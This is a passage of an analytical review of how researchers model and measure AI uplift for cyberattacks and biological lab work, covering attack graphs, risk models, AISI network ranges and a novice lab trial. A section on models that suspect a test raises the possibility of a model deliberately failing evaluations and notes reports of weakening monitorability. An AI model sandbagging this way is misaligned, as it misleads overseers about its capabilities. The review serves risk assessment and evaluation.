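Missing links between flaws are a more basic problem than rough probabilities. Jin, Sun and colleagues explain in *GRAPHENE* (2023) that public databases describe flaws in ordinary language, not in a formal format. Before a tool can connect two flaws, someone has to work out what each one requires and what it gives the attacker. Singhal and Ou say this takes a great deal of human effort. A graph would link the two OpenBSD errors only if someone had first recognised that one could trigger the other.

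A graph also leaves out any step nobody has thought of. Schneier recommends having other people add to the tree over several months, but admits that it may still miss an attack. A route missing from an OR gate makes the system look safer than it is. In NIST's network, the database's risk was 0.12 without workstations and 0.47 with them. A requirement missing from an AND gate, such as avoiding an alarm, makes the system look more dangerous than it is. Singhal and Ou say that undiscovered flaws need new techniques.

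### Attempts to build graphs with AI

Jin and colleagues tried to supply the missing links automatically. Their system extracts each flaw's requirements and results from its description, then connects two flaws if the result of one closely resembles a requirement of the other. Similar wording is only weak evidence that an attacker could use one flaw to exploit the other. A chain that a model has built and run, as in Cloudflare's trial of Mythos Preview, is much stronger evidence, but only for the system where it ran.

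More recent projects use large language models. *CVE2AP* (Cui, Scotti and Mirandola, 2026) used them to turn descriptions of flaws into attack paths written in a formal planning language. Ordinary planning software then checked the paths and returned its error messages to the model for another try. At best, 86.9 percent of the paths had correct syntax, and the software could find a complete plan for 78.6 percent. A language model rated the security content of up to 93.1 percent as correct. That is higher than the planner's best figure, which may mean that a model can rate a path as correct even when it lacks a necessary link.

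Each path in this study covers a single flaw, because the instructions required the model to use exactly one flaw and reach exactly one kind of harm. The method could therefore produce the pieces of an attack graph, but the study didn't test whether anyone could join them correctly.

*GARAGE* (Pi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight language models could work out whole routes an attacker might take through a car's computer systems. The team gave the models a collection of 12,786 known flaws and 140 incident reports, and used four documented attacks as test cases. For each attack, they removed the reports about it and hid the car's make and model so the models could not recall the answer.

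Over 320 runs, Pi and colleagues scored the feasibility of each route separately from the security knowledge in it. Once a step was invalid, every later step counted as a failure in the feasibility score. Models with downloadable weights often showed strong knowledge but put together inconsistent routes. The team concluded that the models could produce the broad outline of an attack but that experts had to fill in the technical detail. Newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, have since overtaken those tested, so the results are probably out of date. Another limitation is that a language model did the scoring.

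*Cybersecurity AI* (2026) compares language models' attack graphs with those of human experts in five security exercises. Most models correctly marked the vulnerable points, but their graphs varied in detail and structure. Some of the exercises centred on a single flaw, and finding one flaw is easier than working out how several fit together.

In *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis*, Herttuainen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026) test two methods of finding attack routes on a real case. In December 2015, intruders cut the power to as many as 225,000 customers in Ukraine for about three hours. Using a model of the grid's network, Lockheed Martin trained AI agents to find attack sequences by trial and reward, while Aalto University used a probabilistic attack graph. Both methods found the route in the incident record.

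The test is poor evidence that either method would have predicted the attack route in 2015. The real network's configuration was never public, so the team rebuilt a simplified version from reports of the attack and made assumptions about its hardware and software. The team also limited the agents to techniques attributed to the group blamed for the attack. Both choices made the known route easier to find.

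The probabilities in the graph are rough too. Herttuainen and colleagues treat all the flaws in one program as independent ways to reach the same result. Five flaws that each have a 0.4 chance of working then give a 0.92 chance that at least one works, even if an attacker who can't exploit one of them probably can't exploit the others. But the team used the graph mainly to compare fixes, by setting the probabilities of the flaws on one machine at a time to zero and recalculating the expected damage. By this measure, the industrial control systems were the most important machines to secure. When the team replaced CVSS's exploitability values with Lockheed Martin's threat scores, the same three machines had the highest expected damage.

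## Risk models that place AI assistance in a chain

An attack graph can show how much each fix would lower an attacker's chance of success. Some researchers now use the same gates to estimate how much an AI model would raise that chance. As in the earlier five-step example, small gains on single steps compound. The table shows a project with four required steps. For people who reach a given step, a model can raise the chance of passing it from 0.5 to 0.6.

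| Steps the model helps with | Project's chance of success | Compared with no model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 1 |
| One | 7.5% | 1.2 times |
| Two | 9.0% | 1.44 times |
| Three | 10.8% | 1.73 times |
| All four | 13.0% | 2.07 times |

If a developer adds safeguards only when a model at least doubles people's success rate, tests of single steps will never trigger them. Each test shows the success rate rising by a factor of 1.2, although the rate for the whole project more than doubles. A lower threshold for single steps would help only if the developer knew how many steps there were. Doubling the overall rate takes a factor of 1.19 per step over four steps, but only 1.07 over ten. A factor of 1.07 would raise a success rate of 0.5 to 0.54, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

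### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has a method for applying this arithmetic to realistic attacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, argue that a capability of no concern on its own may become a concern beside another capability or resource. They give no case of this, but the four-step example is one. Their method goes like this:

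1. Choose scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. The lists they use for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, so they keep a few that are plausible, mostly common in the past, and likely to change with AI.
2. Divide each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm per success. The chance of success is itself a chain of steps.
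3. Estimate every factor without AI, using historical data and an expert's review.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do. So far these are benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. Ask experts what value each factor would have if attackers had an AI model that could solve a given benchmark task but nothing harder. The experts estimate alone, discuss their answers, and estimate again.
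6. Combine the estimates by simulation. A computer draws a value for every factor from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a range for the yearly harm.

Expected harm is the product of the four factors, two of which multiply to give the number of attempts. Gains in the factors compound, as gains in the steps do. If AI raised each factor by a fifth, expected harm would slightly more than double, even though an attempt's chance of success might rise only from 0.10 to 0.12. The method can also count the effort that AI saves on easy steps as extra attempts.

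Besides AND-gates and OR-gates, Murray and colleagues use a CHOICE gate for routes where taking one rules out the others. For two independent routes with chances of 40 and 30 percent, an OR-gate gives 58 percent and a CHOICE gate gives at most 40 percent.

Dividing an attack into more steps makes each step easier to estimate. However, experts who each estimate a small part may picture different attacks, and the combined result may then not match any real attack.

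To save the experts' time, the team doesn't ask them how AI would change steps that already succeed about 85 percent of the time or more. Skipping one such step matters little, because AI could make it at most 1.18 times as likely to succeed. But if a chain had four steps at 85 percent, perfect help with all four would make the whole attack 1.9 times as likely to succeed, and the risk model would show no change. The shortcut can therefore hide the kind of combined effect that the method is meant to detect.

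### Results for nine kinds of cyberattack

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by an amateur to espionage by a state. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine took part. Each scenario required 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds, so the experts covered only ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies by a professional criminal group. For the other eight scenarios, the team used estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. They also ran the language model on the ransomware scenario as a check. One human expert reviewed all the language model's estimates for implausible figures.

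The indicators were two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench consists of real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The team compared a world without AI with two levels of AI. The first was the best models of October 2025, and the second was a hypothetical model that can solve every task in both benchmarks. The first level is out of date. The team credited the best models with solving 55 percent of Cybench, but by July 2026 Anterola and colleagues listed about 93 percent of the benchmark as solved.

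With the 2025 models, estimated yearly harm was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most for amateur phishing, where AI can write personalised emails and collect information about the victims. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. With the hypothetical model, the estimates were higher again. Murray and colleagues also report three narrower measures:

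- **Success.** With the 2025 models, an attack's chance of success rose in seven scenarios. The exceptions were espionage and data theft with purchased passwords. With the hypothetical model it was higher still in every scenario except espionage, where it was about the same.
- **Volume.** Attackers generally launched more attacks. The increase was largest for amateur phishing and for data theft with purchased passwords, while espionage attempts fell with the 2025 models.
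- **Choice of target.** Two pairs of scenarios tested whether AI lets attackers take on larger victims. For ransomware there was no clear sign of this, because the number of groups attacking small companies grew while the number attacking large ones hardly changed. For sabotage of infrastructure, more attackers turned to large facilities, but successful attacks still increased more at small ones.

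To find what drove the changes, the team took the logarithm of each factor's change, so that multiplied effects could be added and each factor given a share. If the number of attackers doubles and the harm per success quadruples, the first is assigned a third of the increase and the second two thirds. None of the four factors was the main driver across the scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest. The language model's explanations were that more attempts would attract the police and that attackers lacked the infrastructure for them. The attack steps AI helped with most were getting into the victim's system, running code there and doing the final damage, but this varied a lot between scenarios.

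A developer that measured only success rates would therefore miss part of the effect in many scenarios. This finding depends on the relative size of the factors, where estimates from the human experts and the language model differed most. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### Ten pathways and a total in dollars

Anterola and colleagues quantified the risk of cyberattacks but found too little evidence to do the same for biological attacks. Within each pathway, they treated the required steps as an AND-gate and the ways of getting in, such as phishing or a software flaw, as an OR-gate. They then added up the expected harm from all the pathways.

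Their example of a chain is the takeover of a company's network. Seven of its steps can fail, and each has an estimated chance of success: getting in (0.60), running code (0.50), gaining higher privileges (0.70), moving to other machines (0.65), collecting data (0.90), taking the data out (0.85) and causing the final damage (0.80). The product is 0.084, so the attack fails about eleven times in twelve even though no single step looks very hard.

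Anterola and colleagues took these values from SaferAI's ransomware scenario, although a network takeover has different bottlenecks. To see how much this matters, they varied the values for the two steps that seem hardest in a takeover: moving to other machines (0.50 to 0.80) and taking the data out (0.70 to 0.95). The result ranges from about 0.05 to about 0.12.

A range of 0.05 to 0.12 understates the uncertainty, because the other five steps are uncertain too. SaferAI's published ranges for three of them are 0.20 to 0.90 for running code, 0.25 to 0.90 for gaining privileges and 0.75 to 0.95 for collecting data. The chain would succeed 1 percent of the time if all three were at the bottom of their ranges and 20 percent if all three were at the top, though neither extreme is likely.

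Anterola and colleagues replace 0.084 with 0.60 when they calculate harm, because Mythos Preview completed six out of ten attempts at an attack on a test network. They describe both figures as estimates of the same quantity and leave the sevenfold gap as an open question. The figures probably measure different things, since 0.084 looks like a baseline for human attackers, while 0.60 is an AI model's score in a test. At least three of the seven values match SaferAI's estimates for criminals without AI, and SaferAI put the whole ransomware attack at about 10 percent without AI.

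The size of the uplift depends on the baseline. The harm calculation assumes that criminals without AI already succeed at this kind of attack half the time, so a success rate of 0.60 is an improvement of a fifth. If they succeeded at a rate of only 0.084, 0.60 would be about seven times the baseline.

The calculation starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues divide this among ten pathways, then estimate how many extra attempts there would be if anyone could use a model like Mythos Preview through a public service. Four of the ten show how the sum works:

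| Pathway | Extra attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing passwords by phishing | 16 million | 0.12 | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Tricking staff into making payments | 300,000 | 0.20 | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 5,000 | 0.60 | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Disrupting critical infrastructure | 1.2 | 0.002 | $3 billion | $7 million |

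The ten pathways add up to $67.9 billion a year. Common low-skill crime, such as phishing, payment fraud and simple malware, accounts for 73 percent of this. The individual losses are small, but there are millions of them.

The total therefore depends very little on whether an AI model can complete a difficult chain. By Anterola and colleagues' figures, a model that failed every attempt on the test network would still add $49.9 billion. A developer that relied on this total would learn mostly about phishing and fraud, and hardly anything about the sophisticated attacks that the test network imitates.

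The sum also leaves out some of the compounding, because it applies AI's higher success rates only to the extra attempts and assumes existing criminals gain nothing from the same tools. If existing criminals reached the same success rates in the six pathways where AI improves them, added harm would rise by another $96 billion, to about $164 billion. That is probably too high, because some of these criminals won't use AI or won't benefit from it. But excluding their gains affects the total more than most of the details in the table do.

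### Inputs that the modellers chose

Apart from the worldwide total and the results on the test network, nearly all the numbers in this calculation are Anterola and colleagues' own judgments, as they state repeatedly. They chose the values for the ten pathways to add up to $500 billion, so raising one value requires lowering another. They call the dominance of low-skill crime "a modelling choice rather than an independent finding".

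SaferAI's baselines are based on more evidence, but they still required guesses. Murray and colleagues found no direct data on how many ransomware attacks a ten-person group attempts each year. They used three indirect methods, which gave 150, 350 and 400, and settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500. The 350 came from evidence that each member carries out three or four successful attacks a year, combined with a 10 percent success rate. At that rate, 200 attempts would give the group 20 successes a year, fewer than the about 35 suggested by the evidence on successes.

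The team's main safeguard is expert review, which it tested on a small scale. It changed three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario, then gave the scenario to one reviewer with a warning that some values might be false. The reviewer objected to all three changed values. For the step of running code, the team had replaced its own estimate of 50 percent with 85 percent, and the reviewer suggested 60 percent.

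This is some evidence that a reviewer will catch large errors, at least after a warning. It doesn't show whether 50 or 60 percent is right, and the team warns in its notes on all three steps that the source material is weak. Small errors compound just as small amounts of help do. If the estimate for every step in a seven-step chain were 50 percent when the true value was 60, the result would be too low by a factor of 3.6.

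Errors in the baseline affect comparisons less than totals. If the number of attackers is wrong by the same factor with and without AI, the error cancels when the analyst divides one result by the other. This supports Murray and colleagues' advice to use the results for setting priorities and seeing the direction of change. Errors in the estimated effect of AI don't cancel, and a language model produced that estimate for eight of the nine scenarios.

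### Language models standing in for experts

The ransomware scenario is the only one where Murray and colleagues could compare human experts with the language model. The language model's probabilities for individual steps were within 6 percent of the human estimates on average and never more than 15 percent away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70 percent lower. Because the risk model multiplies these factors, the humans' estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times as large as the language model's.

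The team acknowledges that the other eight scenarios may therefore understate the effect of AI. But the human experts' estimates could be too high, since nobody knows the true values. The experts also made mistakes. One gave a value a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

The language model sometimes predicted less help from an AI model that could solve harder tasks, even though it was instructed to assume that such a model could solve all the easier ones too. It also gave ranges that were too narrow, which partly explains why harm appeared to fall in two scenarios.

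The method calculates the average of an unbounded quantity from its lowest value, best guess and highest value, using this formula:

Average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline for some quantity has a best guess of 10, a range of 1 to 100 and an average of 23.5. If the language model then predicts that AI will raise the best guess to 12, with a range of 8 to 16, the average falls to 12 because the high values are gone. Murray and colleagues identify this effect. They also report the language model's explanation that the AI tools of 2025 would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. The published totals don't separate the two causes, so the apparent benefit of AI in espionage is weak evidence that AI made espionage less harmful.

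The team defends the approach on practical grounds. Human experts need weeks or months for one scenario, and few people know both AI and cybersecurity well. A language model that only matched human forecasters would make many more scenarios feasible. The plan is reasonable, and newer models may well be more consistent than Claude Sonnet 4.5. But five versions of one model lack the independence of five experts, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate.

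### Steps that succeed or fail together

Both risk models treat the steps as more independent than they are. In Murray and colleagues' study, experts estimated the chance of success at each step given success at the step before it. This is correct if the experts picture only attackers who have passed every earlier step, but not if they picture everyone who could pass the previous one.

In the earlier example where half the people were skilled, 82 percent of those who passed the first step also passed the second. Using that figure for every later step of a seven-step chain gives a 15 percent chance of success. The actual chance is 24 percent, because almost everyone who passes the first few steps is skilled.

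Leaving out such connections can also exaggerate the effect of AI. In the four-step example, the 2.07-fold increase assumes that 0.5 and 0.6 are the chances of success for people who reach each step. If they are instead averages over everyone, and the same people pass or fail all four steps, the project succeeds 50 percent of the time without the model and 60 percent with it. That is only a 1.2-fold increase, and all of it would appear in a test of any single step.

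Murray and colleagues reply that each scenario already specifies the type of attacker and target, which removes much of the variation in skill. Estimates for different steps also depend on the same benchmark scores, which accounts for some of the correlation between them. The method can include a shared cause such as skill, but the team left this out of the cyber study for simplicity. The team also left out any link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although more people would presumably try an attack if it became easier.

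Pathways can also be connected. Anterola and colleagues add up password theft and ransomware as though they were separate, but note that ransomware attacks often begin with stolen passwords. One of SaferAI's scenarios covers criminals who sell such access to others. The team analysed the theft in detail but could only roughly estimate the harm the buyers then cause. It suggests connecting that scenario to the ransomware one. Anterola and colleagues likewise propose replacing their sum with an attack tree.

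### How exact the totals are

A figure like $67.9 billion is less precise than it looks. The estimate of worldwide cybercrime behind it has a 90 percent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which alone would move the result anywhere between $13.6 billion and $135.8 billion. Anterola and colleagues used single values throughout and put off the simulation step of SaferAI's method, which would have given a range.

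They reply that their only strong claim is that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. They take the $1 billion figure from California's legal definition of a catastrophe, which applies it to a single incident rather than a yearly total. The claim holds across the whole range for worldwide cybercrime, and it would still hold if AI produced a tenth as many extra attempts as they assume. But they did not vary that assumption, and their formula would give zero if AI produced no extra attempts.

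Anterola and colleagues also assume that defenders gain nothing from AI. If better defences cancelled half the added low-skill crime, the total would fall to $43.1 billion, and if they cancelled all of it, $18.25 billion would remain. They conclude that their main claim doesn't depend on low-skill crime. This is right for a model that can complete six out of ten attacks on the test network, but for a model that completes none, less than $1 billion would remain without the added low-skill crime.

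The ranges on SaferAI's totals describe uncertainty about the average harm, not how bad a rare attack could be. If a few attacks cause most of the damage, experts who think about typical cases will underestimate the average. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme events separately. Their scenarios also tend to involve attacks that have happened before, so they are likely to omit kinds of attack that only AI makes possible.

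The main argument for publishing such uncertain numbers is that people can check and dispute them. A prediction that damage will rise tenfold is easier to refute than a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime. Numbers also show where experts disagree. In the ransomware scenario, human experts and the language model largely agreed about the steps of the attack but disagreed about how many people would attempt it and how much damage they would do. Research on the number of attackers would therefore do more to resolve the disagreement than another benchmark of hacking skill.

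Nobody has yet checked the predictions against real outcomes. Murray and colleagues expect that once AI models can solve all of BountyBench, ransomware groups will make enough additional attacks for security companies to notice a large increase. But attacks and AI models are both changing quickly, so it would be hard to show that AI caused the increase. The team considers controlled trials a cleaner test and plans to publish its predictions before the results are known.

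## Trials of help with single steps and with whole tasks

A risk model multiplies estimates for the steps of a chain because nobody has measured the whole chain. A trial can measure the whole chain, and if the testers also measure each step separately, they can check whether success on the steps predicts success on the whole. The most useful evidence so far comes from trials in which AI models attacked simulated networks on their own and trials in which novices did laboratory work with a model's help.

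### A simulated attack with 32 steps

Anterola and colleagues' success rate of six in ten for Mythos Preview comes from a test on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built to find out whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack. The network has about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected database. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), testers group the steps into nine milestones so that a run that stops early still gets a score. A run can use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and most models get ten runs.

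If every step were equally hard, the average number of steps completed would predict how often a model finishes. For a model that passes each step with probability p and stops at its first failure:

Average steps completed = p + p^2 + p^3 + … + p^32

Chance of finishing = p^32

The table compares this prediction with results from AISI, Anterola and colleagues, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026).

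| Model | Average steps completed | Predicted chance of finishing | Runs that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 25% | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 46% | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 version | 22 | 46% | 3 of 10 |
| Best US models, summer 2026 | 28.5 | 80% | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Every model finished less often than its average predicts. Ten runs are too few to establish this for any one model, but together the results suggest that some steps are much harder than others. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.3 Codex and GLM-5.2 all averaged about 11 steps, which is consistent with a bottleneck near that point. The token limit may also contribute, because a model that uses most of its tokens on the early steps has few left for the late ones. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit.

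The runs also varied widely around the average. Mythos Preview completed roughly 220 steps in ten runs, and 96 of those came from the three runs it finished. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, not much further than Opus 4.6 got. Most of the gap between the two models' averages therefore comes from the three complete runs.

Counting only complete attacks would miss runs that may still be useful to an attacker, such as one that stops at step 18. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by using the progress a different model had already made on a target.

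### How little ten runs can establish

Anterola and colleagues list Mythos Preview with an average of 22 steps and six complete attacks, and GPT-5.5 with the same average and two complete attacks. The two Mythos figures come from different versions of the model, so they don't show that equal progress led to such unequal success. The version that averaged 22 steps finished three times. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version finished six times, and it gives GPT-5.5 three complete attacks instead of two.

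Even the gap between two and six successes is weak evidence that the models differ in capability. Anterola and colleagues calculate that two successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 3 to 56 percent. The same method gives 26 to 88 percent for six successes. If two equally capable models succeeded in eight of their twenty runs combined, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in six.

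Failures are just as hard to interpret. Anterola and colleagues estimate a success rate below 5 percent for several models that never finished, but a model with a true rate of 20 percent would fail ten straight runs about one time in nine. Ruling out a rate of 5 percent with the usual 95 percent confidence would take 59 straight failures. Claude Opus 4.5 had only five runs with the full token budget.

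### Single tasks compared with the whole attack

AISI also has a large set of single tasks, each testing a skill such as finding a weakness in a website. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 of these tasks and on the simulated network, which is close to a direct test of whether performance on single tasks predicts performance on a whole one.

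Results on the single tasks overstated how well the comparison's two models with downloadable weights would do on the network. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the single tasks at all four levels of difficulty, but on the network it only got as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the single tasks but did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model.

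AISI offers two possible explanations. A model may lack the skill for a particular step, or it may be unable to keep a long attack going. The difference matters for predicting risk, because a person or another model could supply a missing skill, whereas better software around the model might be enough for it to sustain an attack. Because AISI has only a few simulated networks, it treats the comparison as weaker evidence than the single-task results.

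Tests of single tasks can also understate how dangerous a model is. CAISI tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's script engine. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, an attack that lets the attacker run any code on the target, while the best models achieved it for 20 flaws on average. Yet Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of ten runs. The simulated network is weakly defended and has a deliberately planted route, so a model evidently doesn't need to be able to write the hardest kind of browser attack to get through it. A low score on one skill is therefore reassuring only about targets where the attacker needs that skill.

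The easier tests are also becoming saturated: the best models score too close to the maximum for the tests to separate them. AISI's six longest single tasks would each take a human expert at least eight hours. AISI reports that Mythos Preview completed all six every time and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate how long a task the models can handle. Someone who saw only these scores would not know that the same models still failed 4 to 7 out of 10 runs on the simulated network.

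Tests of whole attacks can also miss a model's skills, because a model that fails early never attempts the later steps. In Cooling Tower, another of AISI's simulated networks, the final stage is an attack on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so AISI drew no conclusion about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer version finished three runs in ten. Only a separate test of the industrial part could have shown whether the first version already had the skill for it.

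### A network with no planted route

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports results on a harder network. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI didn't plant a route through it, so a model has to find its own. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the number of runs:

| OpenAI model | Runs that succeeded | Median cost of a successful run |
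|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |

A fault in AISI's equipment cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in twelve runs are a small sample, but they are hard to reconcile with a true success rate below about 74 percent.

AISI had spent five months building the network and expected it to stay difficult for some time. The abrupt change from failing every run to succeeding in every run is less surprising if the models improved at every step. In a 32-step chain, a model that passes each step 90 percent of the time finishes 3 percent of its runs, while one that passes each step 99 percent of the time finishes 72 percent.

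GPT-5.6 Sol's failures aren't conclusive, because AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. The successes came under favourable conditions. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, so the results don't show what a member of the public can do with the model. AISI also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended, so the test is better evidence of what an attacker can do after getting a foothold than of what one can do to break in from outside.

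### Defenders and real targets

Neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy had a security team watching for intruders. On The Last Ones, a model also faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. The lack of defenders could matter a lot in a long chain of steps. If defenders had a 3 percent chance of noticing and stopping an attacker at each of 32 steps, even an attacker who made no mistakes would finish only 38 percent of the time.

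Defenders also make it harder to try again. If runs are independent, a model that finishes three times in ten has a 66 percent chance of finishing at least once in three runs. On a simulated network, another full run costs only the price of its tokens, which AISI put at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. On a real network, defenders may close the route after a failed attempt.

AISI plans to add active monitoring and live responses to its tests, and RAND recommends the same. Until those tests are run, success rates on simulated networks are a poor guide to attacks on well-defended companies. They are a better guide to attacks on small organisations with no security team, although simulated networks also lack the ordinary users and varied software of real ones.

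AISI used several models to look for weaknesses in a real computing system rather than a simulation, and one found a five-step chain that let an ordinary user reach other people's data. Finding it cost less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. As in Cloudflare's trial, the system's defenders arranged the search, so it shows that models can find chains in real systems but not that they can use them unnoticed.

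### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently if it thinks it is being tested. If it held back during a test of ability, its score would understate what it can do, and the testers might not notice. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

This possibility makes failures harder to trust than successes, since a model can deliberately fail at something it can do. Suspecting a test could also raise a model's score, because a model that recognises The Last Ones as an exercise has reason to think a route exists and to keep looking for it. It might also attack a network it believes is fake more readily than a real one, in which case the result would measure its ability but overstate its willingness.

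The same problem could affect trials with people, because a model might give its user more or less help than usual when the questions look like a test. A formal list of exam questions probably looks more like a test than weeks of questions from someone struggling with a real task.

### Novices in a laboratory

The largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work lasted eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 could use the internet, but the team blocked AI tools on their devices. Only four people in this second group reported using AI, so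 contamination was small.

Each participant worked alone on five tasks that together model producing a virus in a laboratory. The team decided in advance that its main measure would be whether a person completed all three core tasks. The assessors didn't know who had used AI.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 |
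| Completed cell culture, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Completed cell culture, among people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

The group with AI did slightly worse on the whole sequence, but two more successes would have put it ahead. It had a higher success rate on four of the five single tasks. None of these differences was statistically significant among all participants, though the difference in cell culture was close to significant, and it was significant among those who attended regularly. People with AI completed cell culture about six days sooner.

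The gain on cell culture could hardly have changed the result for the whole sequence, because more than half of the people without AI also completed that task. If AI had raised success on cell culture by a quarter and changed nothing else, the rate for the whole sequence would have risen from 6.6 percent to 8.2 percent at most, which is too small a change for a trial of this size to detect. The models were less useful for molecular cloning, another core task, where they often gave wrong answers.

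Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of completing a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. For a sequence of three tasks, the same model, which allows for differences between people and between tasks, gives an estimate of only 1.32. If the gain of 1.42 compounded over the three tasks, the figure would be 2.9. One possible reason for the gap is that people who are good at one task tend to be good at the others, so much of AI's help goes to people who fail another task in the sequence.

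The team also divided four of the tasks into smaller steps. On 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group succeeded. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who passes a late step has also passed the earlier ones in that task, so an early lead can persist. It still suggests that AI helped people start tasks and get further with them. Hong and colleagues argue that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually, but the eight-week trial was too short to test this.

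### Why the trial doesn't rule out a large effect

The trial had too few successes to show whether AI makes a large difference to the whole sequence. The ratio of 0.79 has a range of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An 80 percent chance would require more than 300 people in each group.

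When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8 percent of people without AI and 40.4 percent of those with it would complete the sequence, far more than actually did. Specialists and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. In both sets of estimates, AI more than doubled the success rate, and both were too high for people without AI.

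The forecasts were also wrong about which task would be hard. The team had expected novices to struggle with cell culture because it depends on skills people usually learn from a mentor, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. It was much easier than they expected, while molecular cloning and virus production were harder. Judging a chain by its bottleneck can therefore mislead, since the experts had misjudged how hard the steps were even without AI.

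Most earlier studies with people tested planning or finding information, not laboratory work, and their results can look different from those of the laboratory trial. Anthropic's planning trial of Claude Opus 4, a model that the novices in the laboratory could also use, gave a ratio of 2.53. That is just inside the range from the laboratory trial, so the two results don't contradict each other. They also measure different things, since a better plan earns a higher score even if nobody could carry it out. Help with planning may disappear when people have to do the work, and the low success rates in both laboratory groups fit that view, but the two results don't establish it.

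Even the whole sequence in this trial was a set of separate tasks, and participants didn't have to use the result of one task in the next, obtain their own materials or set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues also simplified some of the work, particularly the cloning. The success rate for a complete project would therefore probably be below 5 or 6 percent in both groups, and AI's effect on the missing parts is unknown.

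The participants also had limited skill at using AI. They got four hours of training, and 40 percent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more weren't significantly more likely to complete cell culture, which suggests that asking more questions wouldn't have helped much. Better models might have helped, and the ones in the trial are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced models could do.

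## How model policies count partial help

A trial can estimate how much a model helps, but the developer still has to decide how much help calls for stronger safeguards. The largest developers have written rules for this in their safety frameworks. Nearly all of these rules would require stronger safeguards for a model that helps a lot with a whole harmful project, but a model that helps a little with every step might need them under one company's rules and not another's.

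### Three phrases and three kinds of help

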